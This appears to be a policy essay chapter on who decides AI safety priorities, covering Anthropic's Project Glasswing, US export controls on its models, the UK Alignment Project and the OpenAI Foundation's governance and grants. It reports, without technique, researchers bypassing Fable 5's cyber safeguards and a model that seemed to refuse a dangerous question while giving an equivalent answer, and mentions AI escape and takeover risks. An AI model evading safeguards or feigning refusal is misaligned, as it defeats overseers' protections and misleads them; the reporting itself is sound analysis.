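The agents in Anthropic's study chose their own methods, but people at Anthropic chose which failures to work on, which tests to use and which abilities a fix had to preserve. These choices shape the work more than any instruction about method. For example, political bias wasn't among the ten failures, so the agents had no reason to reduce it and could have made it worse without lowering their scores. A developer also decides how much of its computing power to use for safety.

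In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Leike went to Anthropic, where he worked on the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

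The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and none of what it would acquire later. If the company's computing power had since grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2% of the total. Because the promise was voluntary, the team could do little except complain or leave when it didn't get the chips.

Britain has tried a different arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research outside the large companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's announcement. Companies, charities and other governments contribute money or computing power. Anthropic and Amazon's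 cloud business joined at the start. Business Today (2026) dates OpenAI's grant of $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, to 19 February 2026. That was about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. (The OpenAI Foundation makes grants for model safety separately.)

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a fund that received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, and the fund then supported 60. One project, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, will develop an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another, economists from Yale and MIT will apply the theory of rules and incentives to controlling AI. These researchers can pursue questions that a company has no commercial reason to ask and reach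 conclusions it wouldn't like.

The public body runs the selection, but the companies can have some part in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for a panel independent of the staff who helped the applicants, but also lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. OpenAI said its money wouldn't influence which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That is plausible for the first round, since the timetable put the decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. Anthropic was already a funder by then, so the rule would have allowed it to score applications. Publishing the funders' scores, or at least how often those scores changed a decision, would show how much influence this gives them.

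The fund may also be shorter-lived than it first appeared. In February, the UK AI Security Institute said applications for another round would open in the summer. By August, it said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Automation could make outside researchers more dependent on the companies. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so a university can run the same kind of agents on the small models. But it couldn't have repeated the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic had. A grant can pay for a researcher's time and computing power, but she still needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased system.

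## Project Glasswing and company control over who gets a powerful model

Developers also decide who may use their unreleased models for protection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and said it would not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. This is a form of vetted access, in which only approved organisations may use a model, as with OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind. Carvao (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the launch a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

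### How cyber attacks bear on existential risk

Few people count a cyber attack as an existential risk by itself, and RAND didn't include it among the six hazards it assessed. The worst plausible result looks like a global catastrophe that humanity could recover from. An attack that shut down power grids across a continent could kill a great many people, but the survivors would still have their land, tools and knowledge, and engineers could rebuild the grids. Computers also run different software, so one flaw rarely affects all of them.

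Cyber attacks could make other dangers worse, though. Hackers could steal a powerful AI model or research on a dangerous virus, and a misaligned AI system could escape from its developer's computers. During a crisis between nuclear powers, someone who hacked a warning system could convince one side that the other had attacked. And if cyber attacks shut down hospitals and water supplies during a severe pandemic, a society that would otherwise have coped might collapse.

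Glasswing's partners mostly secure ordinary software, such as operating systems and web browsers. This work reduces these dangers only indirectly, by helping to protect the AI developers and virus laboratories that run the same software.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, but the announcement didn't name them.

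Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The credits were for Anthropic's own product, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value. They covered use of the model, while the much smaller donations could support the people who do the repairs.

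On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which Anthropic admitted had not been well represented in the first group. The Financial Times reported some of the names, including Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

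TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which also drew on the Financial Times, describes the countries as "friendly to the U.S." It names fourteen: nine in Europe and North America, plus Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. None of those named is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, though the list may be incomplete.

The criterion of 100 million people also favours large organisations. A town's water company or a single hospital can't meet it. The criterion is reasonable when places are scarce, because a repair to an operating system protects every hospital that installs it. But it doesn't help protect software that a hospital wrote for itself, or old equipment whose maker has gone out of business.

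### From a flaw to protection

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people have completed several more steps:

1. *Finding.* The model reads a program's code and lists possible flaws.
2. *Confirming.* A security expert reproduces the problem, checks that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. *Reporting.* The finder privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the program.
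4. *Repairing.* The maintainers write a correction, called a patch, and release it.
5. *Installing.* Everyone who runs the program updates it.

Finders customarily wait 90 days before they publish a flaw's details, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. The delay gives people time to install the patch before attackers learn them.

Companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software quickly found flaws. Anthropic reported in its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

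Open-source software was much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security site, copied the May figures for reports and repairs to its mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
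| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers repaired about 3.2 flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

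Much of the backlog builds up before maintainers hear about the flaws. Six outside security firms check the model's findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of the roughly 6,000 confirmed flaws, partly because there were too few people to write the reports. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing. Anthropic had also sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an independent check, sometimes at their request. This reduces the number of findings awaiting review but gives maintainers more to handle. In May, several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

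Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, over 20 times the number of open-source repairs that Anthropic knew of in May. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. So for many defenders, having staff to make repairs probably matters more than having the most powerful model.

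There is no published count for the last step, installing the patches. Anthropic records when maintainers release a patch, but it warns that users may not have installed it. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular expects patches to arrive faster than many companies can install them, leaving "a giant backlog full of good intentions" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026).

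### How far to trust the numbers

The security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He offered no measurements to support his comparison, and some outside tests suggest otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

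His complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, although Anthropic can't safely describe a flaw before someone has repaired it. Anthropic partly addresses the complaint by publishing a code computed from the details of each finding. Once it publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the code, which prevents Anthropic from rewriting the finding later. Until then, the code reveals nothing about the flaw, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the finding is any good.

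*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checked the published records about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that serious. The dashboard showed 421 repairs at the time, but the detailed ledger listed 202. The headline numbers are therefore decent evidence that the model finds many real flaws, but poor evidence of how much danger it has removed.

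Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find the same flaws independently, so can attackers, and Anthropic's silence about the flaws still in the queue doesn't guarantee that they are secret.

### Governments and access

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released a model of this kind, Claude Fable 5, which South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described as the most powerful that Anthropic had made for wider use. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like dangerous cyber work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners.

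Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

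The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including ones from other companies, could do everything in the report, which would mean the bypass gave attackers no new capabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it tested.

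In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the evidence had been only verbal. The company accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders Anthropic had already vetted, although the report concerned Fable 5. On 26 June the government let some of them use it again. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Foreign partners had to wait longer, though they could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview.

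The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give government agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for testing. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

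Since then the US government has helped choose who gets the strongest models. By August Anthropic was working with it to expand Glasswing. Other governments have much less influence. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but it could neither order Anthropic to withdraw the model nor get a British hospital's access restored.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

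OpenAI faced the same choice in September, when it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to ChatGPT's paying users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

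OpenAI restricted some of its model's abilities, whereas Anthropic at first withheld a whole model, including abilities unrelated to hacking. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic moved to much the same approach as OpenAI. This approach lets the public benefit sooner, but it relies on the safeguards working. It also blocks people with good intentions, because a hospital engineer looking for flaws in the hospital's own system may have to make the same request as someone trying to break into it.

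Anthropic has tried to get around this by sharing the model's results without sharing the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for anything else, and a person must approve each patch. The service seems the most promising way to reach smaller defenders, especially if it is built into security products they already use, but when it began in August it was open only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, some of it for repairs. The credits can pay for Claude to draft patches, but volunteers will still have to review them.

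### Whether a company should choose

Speed is the best argument for leaving the choice to the company. Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, so a public body that took a year to choose users would have used up the whole head start. No public body was ready to run such a programme in April, and the president's executive order on advanced AI and security came eight weeks after Glasswing began. But Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for this work.

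Anthropic also knew the model better than anyone else. It could test Amazon's report against other models and change the classifier within weeks. An outsider's decision can be clumsy, as when the June order cut off defenders along with everyone else. But governments need not always do this badly. With the early access that Anthropic has now promised, officials could raise such a problem before a release.

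The first objection to Project Glasswing concerns Anthropic's commercial motive. Anthropic filed to go public in the same week as the June expansion, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026). Free credits can turn partners into paying customers, and a model that its maker considers too dangerous to sell gets a lot of publicity. The security companies in the first group also gained an advantage over competitors outside it. But Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, and its partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models. Its commercial motive doesn't show that it chose badly.

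A more serious problem is that an organisation Anthropic turns down cannot appeal to any public body, and the people who depend on that organisation may never learn that it applied. Foreign hospitals and utilities have twice been among the last to get access, first because of Anthropic's choices in April and then because of the US government's approvals in June. They have no vote in the company or the government. A company or government could also keep such a model for itself and a few allies, and use that exclusive access to help it seize power.

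Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed some of the same unease. In a November 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making such decisions. When asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said no one had.

Letting Anthropic choose who got access was defensible in April, when the alternative was probably a long delay or no programme at all. It becomes harder to defend with each month that nobody sets up the independent body Anthropic proposed. Meanwhile, health ministries could nominate hospitals, including foreign ones, and an outside panel could hear complaints from organisations Anthropic refuses. Neither step would have to slow down the partners who already have access.

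On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider range of security professionals through three levels of access. It said it would move Glasswing's members into the level called Specialized Access. Security teams apply to Anthropic for the level they want.

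## The OpenAI Foundation as a setter of priorities

Foundations direct work on existential risks mostly by funding it, while a company can do so by choosing who gets a model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its name for society's defences against harms from AI. In 2024 it gave away only $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

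### What the Foundation owns and controls

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it completed a recapitalisation, which reorganised its ownership. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

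The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation may appoint the company's directors while it holds these shares. It can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the holders of about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it.

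State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware could have challenged the reorganisation. They agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, which also appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The most important are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
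- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The company must give the Foundation access to its models, research and staff, free of charge.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, must not sit on the company's board.

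The last commitment matters because the two boards are nearly the same. At the reorganisation, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives as directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They joined both boards, and their companies are significant customers of OpenAI, according to a later update from Not For Private Gain (2026).

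In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). If nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment gives Delaware the second director it asked for who isn't on the company's board. California asked for one such "current" director besides Kolter. If "current" means already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count.

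Christiano's arrival does suggest that the board will admit a critic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter partly answered this in court in May 2026, when he testified that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. OpenAI hasn't said when or why. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff.

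### How its wealth depends on the company

By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. If the company lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it planned to give away in the year starting in March 2026. A decision by the safety committee to stop an important release could therefore cost the Foundation far more than all its safety grants.

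The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year on average. If the price rose only ninefold, the warrant would pay nothing. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would make the Foundation favour speed when the public might need caution. The warrant can also reward gambling, because it becomes valuable after a very good outcome but pays nothing after either a mediocre or a disastrous one. The Foundation's ordinary shares discourage such gambling, since a disaster would make them worth much less.

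The Foundation could weaken this dependence by selling ordinary shares to pay for grants. Its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so it could sell ordinary shares and stay in control.

### The money so far

OpenAI announced the $25 billion commitment in October 2025 without a timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. That annual spending would be about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain compares this with the 5% that American law would require of a private foundation, which would be $10 billion a year. But the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and a new staff would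 probably waste a lot of money if it tried to give away $10 billion in a year.

By September 2026 it had announced the following programmes:

| Programme | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, for community groups | 2025 | $50 million, and another $50 million for 2026 |
| AI for Alzheimer's disease | April 2026 | $100 million |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | May 2026 | $250 million |
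| AI resilience | June 2026 | more than $130 million, not yet final when announced |
| Public Data for Health | September 2026 | more than $125 million |

*OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) gives the figures for Alzheimer's and jobs. Excluding the first $50 million, the table adds up to about $655 million, a fifth of it for AI resilience. So most of the money the Foundation has announced is for purposes other than protecting against catastrophe.

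The community fund is the most open part of the Foundation's giving. More than 3,000 nonprofits applied in its first round. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that outside advisers reviewed the applications, the board made the final decisions, and the winners included journalism organisations and dance companies. The first wave gave $40.5 million to 208 groups, which could spend it as they liked, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

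The $17.2 million AI resilience grant for SecureBio's early-warning system would be about 13% of the June total, if that total includes it.

### Grants from the company

OpenAI the company also makes grants, which are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. In August 2026, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 projects from more than 400 applicants. The awards came from the company, which published the announcement on its website under "Global Affairs" without mentioning the Foundation. Semafor also reported the awards as OpenAI's, with a comment from Chris Lehane, a company executive. The company had run the call for proposals as well. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) asked applicants to name the idea in OpenAI's policy paper that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", so they could disagree with OpenAI but had to start from its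 ideas.

The awards were small. The 14 projects share $1 million in cash, about $71,000 each on average, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Nine of the projects are about the economy. One of the other five, at the Institute for Security and Technology, will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself beyond human control.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, also won an award. Its project will examine how model developers and biosecurity experts in different countries can legally share information about AI's biological risks, and does not address nuclear weapons. In *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, Scientific American could not establish how much the nonprofit received.

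The Foundation may sometimes pay for things OpenAI, the company, would otherwise have bought. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their partnerships with company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for workers.

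### Who chose the areas, and what they left out

Taylor's March note listed three areas for AI resilience: young people, biosecurity and model safety. In June Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, added cybersecurity. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and runs the Foundation's resilience programme. He gave these reasons for the four areas:

- *Biology.* AI could make it easier to design dangerous pathogens. The Foundation will favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
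- *Cyber.* Large companies can pay for their own protection, so the Foundation expects to help important organisations with less money. This could reach the small hospitals and water companies that Glasswing's criteria excluded.
- *Model safety.* AI companies already invest in it, but Zaremba also wants independent institutions that evaluate models, and more alignment research.
- *Young people.* They are often the first to use AI, and families and schools lack good evidence about how it affects them.

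Neither Taylor nor Zaremba describes any public consultation on this list, or any comparison with the risks it omits. In 2025 a temporary commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, gave the nonprofit nonbinding advice to consult communities extensively. Taylor credits the commission with the idea for the community fund, but not with the choice of risks.

The list covers two of RAND's six hazards, AI and pandemics. It leaves out nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. A programme about harms from AI has little reason to include asteroids. It has more reason to include nuclear war, because RAND expected AI to amplify that risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, though they would have given AI the largest share of any extra money. Zaremba's test was whether a risk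 was large and near and whether the work would have an immediate impact. A foundation applying that test could reasonably leave nuclear war to others, provided others are working on it.

Leaving concentration of power off the Foundation's list is harder to defend. A small group that used AI to take control of a country would be doing harm with AI by any definition, and the group might well be a frontier developer or its allies. The Foundation would be in an awkward position if it paid people to guard against the company it controls and depends on for money. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to fund the work, but it also means the Foundation's list isn't a neutral guide to which harms from AI are worst.

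### The case for letting it choose

Some kinds of protection have no paying customers, and governments are slow to fund them. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) make this case for scientific data in *Public Data for Health*, arguing that a dataset may be very valuable to the public and still never exist because no single institution gains enough from creating it. SecureBio's system faces a similar problem, because a city that pays for early warning also helps every other city, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. If the grant persuades governments to take over, as SecureBio hopes, the public will have decided whether to keep a system that a private funder tested.

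A foundation can also move quickly. The OpenAI Foundation announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research the month after it named the head of that programme. The SecureBio grant took longer, coming more than a year after SecureBio's Jeff Kaufman first talked to Yo Shavit, then on OpenAI's national security policy staff, in May 2025. Much of that time passed before the Foundation had any full-time staff. Some of it was spent checking SecureBio's work, which is a good use of time before granting $17.2 million.

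Shavit's part in this also shows the value of inside knowledge. He was already thinking about models that could help attackers cause pandemics while at OpenAI, before he moved to the Foundation. An outsider would have had to guess how soon such models were coming. The Foundation's right to use OpenAI's unreleased research and models should give it more of this foresight, though its expectations about the future will mostly be those of OpenAI's staff.

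Finally, the Foundation is one funder among many. It can't forbid anyone to work on preventing nuclear war, and a donor who thinks its list is wrong can fund what it omits. A bad choice by the Foundation would therefore do much less damage than one by a single world fund for existential risk, but only if other donors fill the gaps. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave that field, and no other donor was obliged to replace it.

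### Kaufman's doubts about taking the money

Kaufman has written about why SecureBio might have refused the grant. When he first told his colleagues about his talks with OpenAI, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not building models that help people cause pandemics. He thought this was largely fair, but he also thought that the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped, because other companies were pushing ahead too.

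One of his concerns was independence. One of SecureBio's two divisions runs the detection system, and the other tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers. The grant pays only for detection and puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. Kaufman says the Foundation insisted on this too and wanted to check that SecureBio's policies were strong enough. Even so, the testers might go easy on OpenAI in the hope that their colleagues would get another grant.

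Kaufman's best evidence against this comes from April 2026, when the testers were examining OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found that the model would seem to refuse a dangerous question and then give a closely related answer that served the same purpose. They published this while the Foundation was still deciding on the grant. This is real evidence because the testers knew about the grant and had an obvious opportunity to keep quiet.

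But one blunt report can't rule out the danger that Kaufman himself considers most realistic, a gradual drift towards generosity that nobody asks for. The grant funds a one-year plan, so the question of renewal will come up soon and may recur. Kaufman also points out that the company pays SecureBio directly for some tests, including the one on GPT-5.5, which is a closer tie than the grant. It would help if other organisations with other funders tested the same models, so that readers could see whether SecureBio's reports had become milder than theirs.

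He also worried that better defences might make developers less careful. If executives believe that SecureBio will catch an outbreak early, they may spend less on stopping their models from helping to cause one. Suppose a detection system cuts the expected harm from each attack by 30%. Total harm still falls unless developers' carelessness increases the number of attacks by more than about 43%, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. If the system cuts the harm by only 5%, an increase of just over 5% cancels the benefit. A weak system could therefore do more harm than good if executives believe it is strong.

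Kaufman thinks the effect is real but small. Developers have stronger reasons to keep their safeguards, such as their reputation, legal liability and conscience, and early detection covers only one of several ways to cause mass harm with biology. He adds that if he thought the effect was large, he ought to visibly raise the risk to frighten others into acting, which would be a terrible idea. This reply is convincing for a grant of $17.2 million, but it would be less convincing for a national system that politicians had praised as protection.

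His largest concern is that the grant could give OpenAI political cover. The company could cite it as proof that it takes biological risk seriously, even though the Foundation made the grant. If that eased the pressure for something more costly and more useful, such as delaying a model, the public would be worse off. Kaufman answers that people shouldn't accept the excuse, and should keep pressing all the frontier developers to slow down and governments to regulate them. This is his weakest reply, because it depends on people whom SecureBio doesn't control. SecureBio can publish unfavorable findings about OpenAI's models, but it can't stop the company from mentioning the grant to a legislator.

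Still, refusing the money would have given OpenAI one fewer thing to boast about, and there is little other reason to think it would have changed how the company builds its models. Accepting it should bring much faster warnings, so Kaufman was probably right to take it. That doesn't settle whether the Foundation should have been the one offering it.

### Power that nobody voted for

Political theorists have asked the same question about rich donors in general. Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), treats large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power that citizens should scrutinise like any other. Unlike an unpopular company or politician, a foundation has no customers or voters to lose, so it can carry on indefinitely. In the United States it also gets tax advantages, so other taxpayers help pay for its preferences.

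Reich thinks foundations can serve democracy if they run slow, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid, and leave the public to decide which results to adopt. SecureBio's grant fits this description well, though a permanent private system that governments came to rely on would fit it badly.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that a gift can be objectionable even when it does good, because it can put people in a subordinate position or take over decisions that citizens should make together. On this view, the Foundation has to do more than choose well, because someone in Lagos or Jakarta might agree with all four of its areas and still have had no part in choosing them.

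The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the nearest thing the Foundation has to an electorate. The Delaware Department of Justice says its attorney general represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Yet only the voters of each state can remove its attorney general. Both can enforce the commitments they obtained, but neither has any obvious power to make the Foundation add nuclear war to its list.

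A separate complaint is that the firm creating a danger shouldn't choose the remedy. In an essay about AI leaders who warn of extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) said that people should distrust anyone who wants to profit from bringing fire and "be trusted as the firefighters". Zaremba also compares AI to fire. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath, so people need to be resilient to the outcomes. He said societies made fire and electricity safe with fire departments, building codes and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories.

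The comparison partly weakens his argument. Fire insurers, who lose money when buildings burn, helped start Underwriters Laboratories, whereas the Foundation makes money when OpenAI sells more AI. Building codes are also laws that builders must follow. Three of the Foundation's four areas mostly help the rest of society cope with AI, and none of them is about whether developers should build it more slowly.

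The Foundation could answer that, unlike any other donor, it can stop a release through its safety committee. This answer is strong if the committee uses that power. But when lawyers asked Taylor at the 2026 trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A Foundation that sees itself this way might give too little attention to OpenAI's products, even while it spends a great deal on helping others survive them.

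### The malaria dispute of 2008

The Gates Foundation is a precedent for private money on this scale. By 2008 it had put about $1.2 billion into malaria, a disease that drug companies had neglected because most of the patients were poor. That February The New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme. Kochi complained that many of the leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel". He wrote that their funding was linked, so each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and that independent reviews were becoming hard to get. He described the foundation's decision-making as accountable to nobody but itself.

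He also objected to pressure to recommend giving babies a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. Kochi thought the evidence was too weak. But a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the trials later in 2008 and judged the treatment worth pursuing. A pooled analysis published in 2009 found that it prevented about 30% of malaria cases in the first year of life. In 2010 the World Health Organization recommended it for parts of Africa where malaria was common and the drug still worked, though few countries adopted it.

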